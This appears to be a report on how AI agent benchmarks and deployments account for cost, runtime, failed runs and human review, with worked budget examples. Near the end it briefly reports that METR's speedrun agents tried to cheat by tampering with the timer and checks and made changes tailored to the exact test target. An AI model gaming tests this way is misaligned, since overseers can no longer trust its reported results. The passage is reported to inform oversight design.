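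*InferenceBench* (2026), in which agents try to make a language model run faster, separates the cost of model usage from the cost of GPU time. A full evaluation takes 12 two-hour runs, or 24 GPU-hours, which cost $47.76 at $1.99 per hour. The total cost ranges from about $70 to $1,650, depending on the agent's model, so GPU time accounts for about two-thirds of the cost of the cheapest evaluation and 3% of the most expensive. *ResearchGym* also estimates both costs, and *BIABench* (2026), on the analysis of microscope images, has an appendix on token, runtime and cost accounting.

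Other papers report only part of the cost. *ScienceFlow* (2026) reports its research agent's model usage on MLE-bench, where an agent earns a medal if it does as well as the top human competitors. For a run that wins a medal, the reported cost covers only the usage up to the first result good enough to earn one. A user with a new research problem has no medal threshold to stop at and would have to pay for the whole run. The figure also excludes the cost of the GPUs.

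*Praxist* (2026), about another agent tested on MLE-bench, reports limits on GPU use instead of measurements. Each task could use up to eight GPUs at once for 24 hours, or 36 hours for five of the tasks. The maximum for all 75 tasks is therefore 14,880 GPU-hours, about eight times the standard 1,800 and on much faster chips. The actual total could be far lower.

### Failed runs and conflicting rules

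Failed runs can disappear before anyone calculates a score or a cost. *Rollout Cards* reviews the code of 50 repositories that calculate results for agents and language models. None of them shows the number of failed, crashed or skipped runs next to the headline score. Eleven silently count serious failures as part of the score, 31 drop failures without showing how many, and nine record them elsewhere. These add up to 51 because one repository has two scoring methods.

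Dropping failures can change a comparison. On SWE-bench Verified, two harnesses used the same version of GPT-4o. One submitted no repair for 50 of the 500 problems, and the other submitted none for four. The harnesses' scores differ by 15.6 percentage points if missing repairs count as failures, but by only 13.3 points if they are excluded.

The sample isn't random because the researchers chose the repositories deliberately. It also consists of software, whose users can still count the failures themselves. For example, *RLE-Bench* reports seven failed runs for GLM-5.3 Flash, all because the agent didn't submit its work before time ran out.

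The same audit lists 37 cases in which two reporting rules or tools give different results: 22 for scores, nine for tokens or cost, and six for time. In one case, the same request appears as 260,421 input tokens in one log and 130,213 in another because the logs count cached tokens differently. In another, a tool estimated the cost of a request at $0.091, but the provider charged $0.054.

The repository of OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop tasks, contains two scripts for running the same task. Their times differ by at least 30 seconds because one includes a fixed pause and the start-up of a virtual machine. This is a clearer example of a reporting problem than the largest precise gap in runtime, which is 3.1-fold. That gap is between two programs for training language models, which took 5,189 and 1,657 seconds for the same work on the same hardware. Nobody timed one run in two ways, so the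 second program may simply have been faster.

Only five of the 37 cases compare two results for exactly the same output or request. Four of those five concern tokens or cost, so the evidence that rules conflict is stronger for tokens and cost than for runtime.

### Missing records and expensive runs

Moghadasi and Ghaderi suggest that authors leave out costs because agent benchmarks are expensive to run and the figures would make the results look expensive. They call this speculation. Other papers document practical obstacles but rarely prove why a particular figure is missing.

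The best-documented obstacle is that researchers can't always get the token counts. This happened with the flat-rate subscriptions in *Glite ARF* and the incomplete logs in *NatureBench*. Weinberger and Hozez could not separate reasoning tokens from other output because neither the provider's service nor their own logs listed them separately.

Bai and colleagues point out that flat-rate subscriptions work for chatbots because typical users need a predictable number of tokens, while even a simple agent task can use very many. A company that sells them has little reason to show customers a token count that doesn't affect their bill. This may explain why token counts are hard to find, but it is an inference about the companies' motives.

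The expense of running benchmarks is also well documented. *EarlyEval* (2026), which tries to predict an agent's success before the run ends, estimates that one pass through SWE-bench Verified costs several hundred dollars with a leading model. Developers may need dozens of passes. Chan and colleagues ran MLE-bench 16 times with their best agent, using a total of about 2 billion input tokens, based on the average they report.

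High costs lead researchers to test fewer systems and repeat fewer runs. *cua-speedrun* (2026), a benchmark for the speed of agents that operate computers, states that cost kept it from testing every combination of model, harness and settings. *Praxist* reports a single pass through MLE-bench, with no estimate of how much the result would vary between runs. But expense doesn't explain why a paper omits the cost of the runs it does report, since the team receives a bill for them.

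### Prices and clocks that change

Some researchers are cautious about reporting costs and runtimes because both go out of date. For example, *cua-speedrun* warns that its figures hold only for the providers' speeds and prices during the tests. But readers can update a cost if they have token counts and a dated price list, so the risk of outdated figures is a weak reason to publish nothing.

Methods that make costs easier to compare can also make them differ from what researchers actually paid. *PersonaCUABench* (2026), which tests computer-operating agents on behalf of different kinds of users, calculates every model's cost at full list price and ignores discounts for cached input. By this method, the agents cost $4,737, but 68% of their input tokens came from the cache. With a 90% discount on those tokens, the input would cost 39% of its list price.

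Runtimes depend on hardware, and benchmarks also define them differently. *RLE-Bench* reports wall-clock time, while *TraceBench* (2026), which asks agents to find the cause of faults in time-series data, reports active time. *cua-speedrun* excludes the time needed to prepare the task, start the agent and check the result. These definitions are all reasonable, but the resulting times aren't directly comparable.

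### Leaderboards, secrecy and tests without people

Benchmarks probably omit runtime, token use and human intervention partly because many were designed for language models. Kapoor and colleagues note that researchers have reused many of these tests to evaluate agents. When every model answers each question once, a table of scores doesn't need a column for the number of attempts. The first SWE-bench paper tested models this way, with each writing one repair per problem without an agent harness. Later teams used the same problems for agents that could make hundreds of calls. The reuse is documented, but the claim that it kept these measures off the leaderboards is an inference.

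Commercial secrecy is a more doubtful explanation. Ding and colleagues cite an index of transparency among AI developers, which shows that disclosure has declined and is weakest for training data and computing. Companies may also want to hide what their agents cost to run, but the index doesn't show this. Moghadasi and Ghaderi's impression, by contrast, is that company reports give costs more often than academic papers do. Secrecy would better explain a missing dollar figure for an unreleased model than missing token counts in a university's paper about a public model.

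Benchmark results usually omit human interventions because the tests don't allow any. In MLE-bench, the agent works alone for up to 24 hours, so the number of interventions is always zero. This is a sensible way to compare agents under equal conditions, but it doesn't mean that an agent would need no help in a real project. The two general-purpose harnesses that Chan and colleagues tested often stopped early, sometimes within minutes, although they were told to use the full 24 hours. In a real project, a user would probably have restarted them.

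Chan and colleagues also helped the agents before the test began by modifying all three of their harnesses and fixing many of the most obvious failures. They ask other developers who use MLE-bench to disclose the model, the harness, the hardware, the runtime and any solutions in the agent's instructions. They don't ask for token use or the time people spent preparing the agent.

Papers about research agents report human involvement better, at least in outline. Ding and colleagues examined 24 automated research systems and found that 88% of the papers state where people take part, such as choosing the topic or approving each step. But a reader who knows that a person approved each step still doesn't know whether this took ten minutes or ten days.

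### When leaving cost out makes sense

Price doesn't matter for some questions. If researchers want to know whether any AI system can prove a certain theorem, a proof that cost a million dollars answers the question as well as one that cost a hundred. Kapoor and colleagues also point out that using prices in scientific comparisons of models may favour large companies, which can sometimes run a model more cheaply because of their size.

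A benchmark result has to include the budget, because the budget affects what the model achieves. On MLE-bench, o1-preview won medals in 16.9% of competitions with one attempt at each and in 34.1% with the best of eight. GPT-4o won medals in 8.7% with a 24-hour limit and in 11.8% with a 100-hour limit. With six attempts, GPT-4o reached 17.0%, so someone who saw only that score and o1-preview's single-attempt score would conclude that the two models were equally good.

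A failure is just as hard to interpret without the budget, because the agent may have failed after an hour or after a month. Kapoor and colleagues argue that evaluations must control for cost even when the money doesn't matter, because retries alone can raise a score.

For this purpose, the budget doesn't have to be in dollars. The number of attempts, the token limit, the time limit and the hardware may be enough. But a proxy for cost can mislead buyers. Kapoor and colleagues give the example of Mistral, which advertised Mixtral 8x7B with a chart of accuracy against active parameters, the part of the model used for each token. On that chart, Mixtral 8x7B appears to cost about as much as Llama 2 13B, but one provider charged twice as much for it.

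Hardware limits can also mislead readers, because an agent may not use all the hardware available to it. GPT-4o won medals in 9.1% of competitions on a machine without a GPU, 8.7% with one GPU and 10.2% with two. These differences are within statistical error, and when the researchers read several logs from the two-GPU runs, they found no attempt to use the second GPU. A paper should therefore report both the hardware limit and how much the agent used.

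### Proposals for better reporting

Moghadasi and Ghaderi propose that every evaluation produce a small file with the same five fields as their audit. Its cost section lists input tokens, output tokens, tool calls, elapsed seconds, dollars and the source of the prices. Another section counts failures by type, such as refusals, endless loops and timeouts. They wrote short add-ons that make two open-source harnesses create the file automatically at the end of a run. Leaderboard operators could then ask for the file with each score.

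Automation suits the problem found in the twelve papers, where information was missing but no false statements were seen. However, the file would not be enough for a research agent, because it doesn't separate cached from uncached input and has no place for GPU-hours, waiting time or human work. The program that checks the file only confirms that the required entries exist and have the right format, so a wrong number would pass.

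*Rollout Cards* proposes publishing the full record of each run, including the agent's actions, timing and failures. A card also states the rules used to produce each score and lists what those rules left out. Other researchers can then apply a different rule or study a new question without repeating the runs.

The researchers tested this idea on records that other teams had already published. In one collection of multi-agent runs, the median failed run used 78,523 tokens, almost seven times the 11,586 used by the median successful run. The original evaluation had compared the systems by their success. But full records can be very large or contain private data, so publishers have to state on the card what they removed. A team can also still choose which runs to publish.

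Ding and colleagues call for matched budgets, arguing that a new method has shown an advantage only if it gets a better result for the same budget or the same result for a smaller one. They cite work by Hajimiri and colleagues, in which web agents with added memory or skills rarely did better than a plain agent allowed the same number of tokens. Yet the reporting checklist at the end of Ding and colleagues' survey has no entry for tokens, dollars or GPU-hours. It includes the number of attempts and how the authors chose among them, which covers only part of the budget.

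Dong and colleagues, in their paper on computer-use agents, recommend reporting two dollar figures, the cost per attempt and the cost per verified success. They say both should cover the model, tools, computing environment and checking, and should be reported with the price list used. The costs they list don't include the time people spend supervising.

Complete token records are possible even for long research projects. *Agent-Guided Discovery of Exchange-Correlation Functionals with Physics-based Validation* (2026) describes agents that searched for better formulas for quantum chemistry. Each time an agent submitted a candidate, the software recorded how many tokens the run had used since the previous submission. The totals include failed attempts and list uncached input, output, cache reads and cache writes separately. The run with Claude Opus 5.5 used 251 million tokens, 97% of them cache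 reads, for 397 successful submissions.

The total is more reliable than the figures for single submissions, because work on several candidates at once, or on summaries of earlier results, can be counted toward whichever submission comes next. One submission has a count of 45.5 million tokens because it was the first after a break between two stages of the project. The average for the Opus run was about 0.6 million.

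### An example report

The table below is a report for an invented run in which one agent tried to improve a model that forecasts rain. It uses the illustrative token prices from the 50-round example and a price of $2 per GPU-hour.

| Item | Reported value | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Result | Forecast error fell from 10.0% to 8.0% | One final test on data the agent had not used |
| Budget | 72 hours, two GPUs, $150 of model usage | Set before the run |
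| End of the run | Agent submitted its report | Harness log |
| Model usage | 0.4 million uncached input tokens, 3.2 million cache writes, 60 million cache reads, 0.8 million output tokens; $72 | Provider's usage records and dated price list |
| Trials | 40 started: 31 scored, 6 crashed, 3 reached their time limit | Harness log |
| Experiment compute | 75 GPU-hours, 13 of them on trials without a score; $150 | Cluster scheduler |
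| Wall-clock time | 60 hours | Harness log |
| Active time | 42 hours | Harness and scheduler logs |
| Waiting time | 18 hours: 11 in the queue, 6 for a person, 1 for the rate limit | Harness and scheduler logs |
| Interventions | 3, taking 30 minutes: approved a download, corrected a file path, restarted the agent | Harness log and supervisor's notes |
| Automatic restarts | 4 | Harness log |
| Preparation and watching | 2 hours and 1.5 hours | Supervisor's notes |
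| Review and rework | 3 hours and 1 hour | Reviewer's notes |
| Earlier runs at the same task | 2: one crashed, one found no improvement; $48 of model usage, 51 GPU-hours ($102), 2 hours of human time | Same sources |

Software could fill in most of these rows, but people have to write down their own hours.

Readers can check several entries against each other. The active and waiting times add up to 60 hours, and the three groups contain 40 trials in total. On two GPUs, 75 GPU-hours take at least 37.5 hours, which fits into the 42 hours of active time. Readers can also update the cost when prices change. If the provider halved the price of cache reads, model usage would cost $57 instead of $72.

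The successful run cost $222 in model usage and GPU time and took eight hours of human work. Including the two earlier runs, the improved forecast cost $372 and took ten hours.

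## Using cost measurements to decide on deployment

At $80 an hour, the human work on the rain forecast cost $800, more than two-thirds of the $1,172 total. A team deciding whether to deploy an agent can estimate the cost of each usable result in the same way.

### The full cost of one accepted result

An accepted result is one that passes the team's review. If a person reviews every attempt, its full cost is:

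full cost = (model usage + experiment compute + hourly wage × review time) / p + set-up cost / n

Here p is the probability that an attempt succeeds, and n is the number of accepted results that share the set-up cost. The first part is the cost-of-pass, except that the cost of each attempt also includes experiments and review. Set-up includes adapting the harness, writing the brief and building tests.

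The table compares two hypothetical agents on a task without paid experiments. The reviewer earns $80 an hour and spends half an hour on each attempt, so each review costs $40.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Model usage per attempt | $2 | $13 |
| Probability of success | 30% | 60% |
| Cost per success without review | $6.67 | $21.67 |
| Cost per success with review | $140 | $88 |

Without review, a success with A costs less than a third as much as one with B. Adding review makes B cheaper, because the team pays for an average of 3.3 reviews per success with A and 1.7 with B. The two agents cost the same when a review costs $9, or about seven minutes of the reviewer's time. The cost of experiments also favors B, because the team pays it on every attempt. If each attempt used $100 of GPU time in addition to review, a success would cost $473 with A and $255 with B.

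Set-up costs can reverse the choice again. If B costs $1,000 more to set up than A, it must produce 20 accepted results before its saving of about $52 per result covers the difference.

Besides the assumptions behind the cost-of-pass, the calculation assumes that every review takes equally long. This is often wrong, because a reviewer can reject a crashed run in a few minutes. Suppose rejecting a failed attempt takes three minutes and costs $4, while checking a good one still takes half an hour. A is then cheaper, at $56 per success compared with $64 for B. Teams therefore need to record review time separately for accepted and rejected attempts.

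### What an undetected error costs

The formula also assumes that the reviewer is always right. Suppose every review again takes half an hour, but the reviewer accepts 20% of wrong results, and each one accepted later causes $1,000 of damage, for instance because other experiments build on it.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Cost per accepted result | $95 | $78 |
| Share of accepted results that are wrong | 32% | 12% |
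| Cost per correct result, without damage | $140 | $88 |
| Cost per correct result, with damage | $607 | $222 |

Missed errors again make both agents look cheaper per accepted result. When the damage from those errors is included, a correct result costs two and a half times the original estimate for B and more than four times for A.

The damage per error also determines how much review is worth paying for. Suppose doubling the review to an hour cuts the share of wrong results accepted from 20% to 5%. The longer review then lowers B's cost per correct result from $222 to $188 if each error does $1,000 of damage, but raises it from $102 to $158 if each error does $100.

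The last step is to compare the agent's cost with a person's. At $80 an hour, B's original $88 buys 66 minutes of human work, so B saves money only on tasks that take a person longer than that. The human figure, like the agent's, should include the cost of mistakes and review.

### The expenditure horizon

In much research, results improve gradually as a team spends more, and the team has to decide how to split its budget between the agent and people. In July 2026, METR proposed a measure for such cases called the expenditure horizon, which is the budget at which an agent and a person achieve the same improvement. In METR's earlier tests, agents did better than people on small budgets and worse on large ones, so people become the better choice above the horizon.

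The horizon is the largest budget x at which the agent's score, s_A(x), is at least the human's score, s_H(x). METR notes in a review of such measures that no finite horizon exists if the agent is ahead at every budget. The horizon can also be unstable when the two scores rise at similar rates.

METR tried the measure on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed quality as fast as possible on eight H100 GPUs. Between May 2024 and April 2026, 82 records cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes.

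To estimate the human cost of a 1% speed improvement, METR interviewed two prolific contributors about six of their records. These took 142 hours and improved the speed by 9.8% in total, or about 14 hours per 1%. METR also had a language model estimate the effort behind each record from the code and discussion, which gave about 16 hours per 1% after correcting for the model's tendency to underestimate. At $150 an hour, 16 hours costs $2,400, which METR rounds to $2,500.

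METR calls this figure highly uncertain and probably too low. It excludes about 500 hours that one contributor spent over the year thinking and talking about ideas. Including them would add about 28 hours to each of that person's 18 records, more than the average of 24 hours per record that the two contributors reported.

Six models each worked alone, with limits of five days and $10,000, starting from a record set in March 2026. The agents' cost covered model calls and GPU time, while the human cost covered only labour. Leaving out the humans' computing costs makes a fairly small difference, because each contributor had spent only $3,000 to $4,000 on computing for all their records. A larger omission is the time people spent evaluating the agents' results, which the agents' cost excludes. METR reran every claimed improvement at least 40 times, and the contest's maintainer judged which changes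 were good enough to adopt.

The reruns showed that the apparent gains from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 were random variation in training time. The other four models had horizons between $600 and $3,300. Claude Opus 4.8 achieved the largest real speed-up, about 1.5%, and GPT-5.5 achieved about 1%. Human labour costing $10,000 would be expected to deliver a 4% speed-up.

The maintainer would have accepted changes worth about 60% of Opus 4.8's speed-up and 50% of GPT-5.5's. METR's headline horizons don't adjust for this. If only acceptable changes count, Opus 4.8's speed-up is about 0.9%. People would deliver that for $2,250, so its horizon is at most $2,250. The limit for GPT-5.5 is $1,250.

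The horizon also depends heavily on the assumed cost of human work:

| Human cost of a 1% speed-up | Horizon of Opus 4.8 | Horizon of GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

Lowering the human cost from $2,500 to $1,000 cuts Opus 4.8's horizon by a factor of 27 and puts GPT-5.5 slightly ahead. A team that uses this measure therefore needs a good estimate of its own staff's productivity, which is harder to get than a token count.

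METR suspects its harness was wasteful. Each agent had constant access to 32 GPUs, and experiments made up 70% to 90% of the cost of most runs. A cheaper harness would reach the same speed-up for less money, but METR doubts it would change the horizon much. If an agent's progress levels off at 1.5%, people can match it for about $3,750, regardless of how much the agent's run cost.

### When to stop paying the agent

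A team should usually stop the agent before the expenditure horizon, because at that point it has saved no money over human work. METR's review also defines the saving at each level of spending as the cost of a person reaching the same score minus the cost of the agent. The table applies this definition to an invented agent, with human work costing $2,500 per 1%.

| Spent on the agent | Speed-up | Human cost of the same speed-up | Saving |
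|---|---|---|---|
| $500 | 0.7% | $1,750 | $1,250 |
| $1,000 | 1.0% | $2,500 | $1,500 |
| $2,000 | 1.2% | $3,000 | $1,000 |
| $3,250 | 1.3% | $3,250 | $0 |

The horizon is $3,250, but the saving is largest at $1,000. Spending the next $1,000 on the agent gains another 0.2%, which people would achieve for $500. This comparison assumes that further human progress costs the same after the agent has made its improvements. If the agent has already made the easy improvements, people may need longer for each further 1%, which would make the saving smaller than it looks.

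### Newer models and human–agent teams

The six models METR tested are no longer the strongest. Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* reports 153 autonomous runs with newer models on a related task. The task was to improve the optimizer, the part of the training program that adjusts the model being trained. Claude Fable 5 closed 81.7% of the gap between the starting point and the human record in 8.7 days, and had closed about 41% after the first 24 hours. Opus 4.8 closed 39.4% of the gap and GPT-5.5 closed 8.1%.

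These results suggest that the horizon has risen, but the size of the increase is unknown because Prime Intellect gives no dollar costs. The tasks also differ in difficulty. METR's agents had to improve on a recent record, while Fable 5 was still behind the human record.

METR's main caveat is that it measured agents working alone, while most researchers use them as assistants. For the same money, people and agents together might do better than either alone, or they might do worse, as in an earlier experiment that METR cites. Testing this would require comparing researchers with and without AI help, which METR considers very informative but hard to organise.

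A company-wide assessment suggests a larger effect than the speedrun does. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), METR's assessment of Anthropic found that capabilities were advancing at roughly twice their earlier rate, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's contribution to research probably explained most of the increase. However, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The assessment covers people and agents working together, so a low expenditure horizon for agents alone is no reason to rule out using them as assistants.

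### What an agent costs per hour of human work

A team without cost curves for its own task may want a general figure to compare with a salary. In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (2025), Toby Ord calculated models' hourly costs from METR's chart of time horizons against money spent per task. He divided the cost of a task at the model's 50% time horizon by the hours a person would need for it.

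A skilled person cost about $120 an hour on this chart. The models' lowest hourly costs ranged from $0.40 for Grok 4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to $40 for OpenAI's o3. The cost rose steeply as each model approached the limit of its ability. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 an hour on two-hour tasks, or about $10 and $240 per task. The longer task therefore cost roughly 25 times as much, though it was only 2.7 times as long. On tasks of an hour and a half, its full horizon, o3 cost $350 an hour, nearly three times as much as a person, and failed half the time.

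Ord found that models with longer horizons also tended to have higher hourly costs, and concluded that there was moderate evidence that costs were growing exponentially. If so, the gap between the tasks an agent can do and the tasks it is worth paying for would widen.

Ord acknowledges that the data are limited. The chart covers only a few models, all now outdated, and Ord did not plot hourly cost against release date. The prices for o3 and GPT-5, which have the highest hourly costs, were estimates based on the older and more expensive o1.

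Ord's method can also overstate the cost of a typical task, because the chart shows the spending limit per task rather than the average spent. Suppose an agent has a two-hour horizon with a limit of $10. It might complete most two-hour tasks for $1 and need the full $10 only for a few longer ones. The method would give $5 an hour, although the agent typically spends 50 cents an hour.

Newer work separates the cost of the best available performance from the cost of a fixed level of performance. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), a reply to a related essay by Ord, argues that the cost of reaching a given capability falls fast. The two findings are compatible because the hardest tasks agents can do may be getting more expensive while last year's hardest tasks get cheaper. A team whose project isn't urgent can therefore save money by waiting.

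Companies' total bills don't settle the question either. In *Bosses Are Blowing More Money on AI Agents*, Landymore (2026) quotes Nvidia vice president Bryan Catanzaro as saying that his team spends far more on computing than on its employees. The quotation doesn't separate spending on agents from other computing costs or include any measure of what the team got for the money.

### Planning for expensive runs

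Average token use can be a poor basis for a budget. *Running a Software Factory Efficiently at Uber Scale* (Medisetty, 2026) reports how many tokens a coding agent used for five database queries. Four took between 903 and 2,200 tokens, and the fifth, which returned 50 rows of a very wide table, took 1,431,594. The median is 1,600 tokens and the mean is about 287,000, so neither is close to what the fifth query used. When a script handled the data outside the model's context, that query took 900 tokens.

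The fewer attempts a team makes, the more one expensive attempt matters. Suppose that 95% of attempts cost $10 and 5% cost $210, for a mean of $20. A team that plans ten attempts and budgets $200 has a 40% chance of overspending, because a single expensive attempt brings the total to $300. A budget of $300 would be enough 91% of the time, and $500 would be enough 99% of the time. With 1,000 independent attempts, a budget about 11% above the expected total would be enough 95% of the time.

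A cap on each attempt works better than a larger reserve. If the harness stops every attempt at $30, ten attempts cannot cost more than $300, and the mean cost per attempt falls from $20 to $11. The team loses whatever the expensive 5% would have achieved. That loss is small here, but on a hard problem the slow attempts may be the only ones that succeed. The cap should also cover experiments, because a limit on tokens alone would have left most of the spending in METR's speedrun tests uncontrolled.

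A stopping rule can end a poor attempt before it reaches the cap. Let r be the expected cost of finishing the attempt, including its review, q the chance that it succeeds, and V the full cost of a success from a fresh start. Continuing makes sense only if:

r / q < V

The rule leaves out money already spent because the team can't recover it. For agent B, V is $88. If an attempt needs another $5 of model usage and a $40 review, r is $45, so the team should continue only if q is above 51%. If each new attempt also needs $100 of experiments, V rises to $255 and the threshold falls to 18%. The team should therefore be more willing to continue an attempt that has already finished its expensive experiments than one it could cheaply restart.

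q is hard to estimate. Agents predict their own token use poorly, so an agent's claim that it is nearly finished is weak evidence. Past runs are a better guide. If only 2 of 40 past runs that had shown no improvement after 50 trials went on to succeed, the team can set q to 5% for the next such run.

### Uber's 2026 AI budget

Caps on single runs don't limit how many runs people start. *After blowing through its entire 2026 AI budget in months* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that Uber used up its annual AI budget in the first few months of the year. The company had encouraged employees to use tools such as Claude Code as much as possible and had ranked engineers by usage. *Uber cuts AI costs even as usage jumps* (Mills, 2026) dates the overrun to the first quarter, while SemiAnalysis, a research firm, reports that the budget for coding agents lasted four months.

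Medisetty, an engineer at Uber, breaks its spending into six terms:

spending = users × sessions per user × turns per session × requests per turn × tokens per request × price per token

Because the terms multiply, moderate growth in several of them can exhaust a budget. If the first five each grow by 25%, spending triples at the same price per token. Lower prices may not offset this growth. Rogelberg cites a Bain & Co. brief which found that token costs halved in a year while the number of tokens used grew by 450%. Together, these changes would raise spending to 2.75 times its earlier level.

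Uber now shows engineers the running cost of their sessions and alerts them at 50%, 80% and 100% of expected spending. A manager has to approve a higher allowance. SemiAnalysis describes a limit of $1,500 per employee per month with case-by-case exceptions, while Medisetty writes that Uber wanted to avoid strict caps. Both descriptions fit a limit that triggers a decision instead of stopping the work. Uber also sends simpler tasks to cheaper models, shortens the context at 400,000 tokens and keeps text in the cache for an hour instead of five minutes.

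Weekly agent requests grew 9.4-fold between February and August, while total spending has been roughly stable since April. With the model held constant, the cost per 1,000 requests fell by almost 34% from its peak.

Uber's public figures show that it pays less for each request, but not every request leads to an accepted result. For its automated agents, Uber also tracks the cost per merged code change and how often engineers later reverse those changes, which is close to the full cost described above. Medisetty doesn't publish those figures, so readers can't tell whether Uber pays less for each useful change. Rogelberg reports that Uber's chief operating officer, Andrew Macdonald, said in May that it was hard to connect the usage statistics with more useful features for customers.

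### How much autonomy to grant

Whether an agent saves money and how much freedom it should have are separate questions. Reducing review lowers the calculated cost, since review accounts for $40 of the $53 that each attempt by agent B costs. Replacing it with a quick check costing $5 would lower the apparent cost of a success from $88 to $30. A team that looked only at this figure would keep removing oversight until something went wrong. Teams should therefore first decide how much oversight the work requires and then compare costs with that oversight included.

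Intervention rates help estimate how many people a deployment needs. If 20 agents each need three ten-minute interventions a day, together they need ten hours of human attention. Two people working eight hours each could provide this and have six hours left between them for review. This estimate assumes that the agents don't all need help at once.

The team can also use the records to find unnecessary approvals. Suppose a supervisor has approved 200 requests for small amounts of GPU time and refused none, and a second person checks a sample and agrees with every decision. The team could then let the agent make such requests alone, up to a fixed limit that bounds the loss if this turns out to be a mistake. The same record would not justify letting the agent delete original data or publish results without approval, because nobody can fully undo those actions.

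A low intervention rate isn't evidence of safety, because the rate is also low when nobody is watching, when users have switched approvals off, or when an agent doesn't ask before it acts. METR's speedrun agents worked autonomously, but METR saw them try to cheat in early versions of the task. It responded by moving the timer and the final check into files that the agents couldn't edit. Even then, some agents made changes that worked only for the exact target in the test, such as freezing part of the model just before the finish.

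Rare failures are also hard to rule out by counting. If a team observes no harmful actions in 100 runs, the true rate could still be as high as 3% of runs (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval). If supervisors notice only 40% of harmful actions, the true rate could be as high as about 7%. At that rate, about 70 of the next 1,000 runs would include a harmful action, and supervisors would miss more than 40 of them.

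Before giving an agent more freedom, a team needs evidence that an intervention log can't provide. It can test the agent on tasks where cheating or exceeding its permissions would be easy, plant errors to measure how many its supervisors catch, and restrict access so that a missed error does limited damage. Spending on these measures belongs in the set-up cost, and a cheaper agent needs them just as much.
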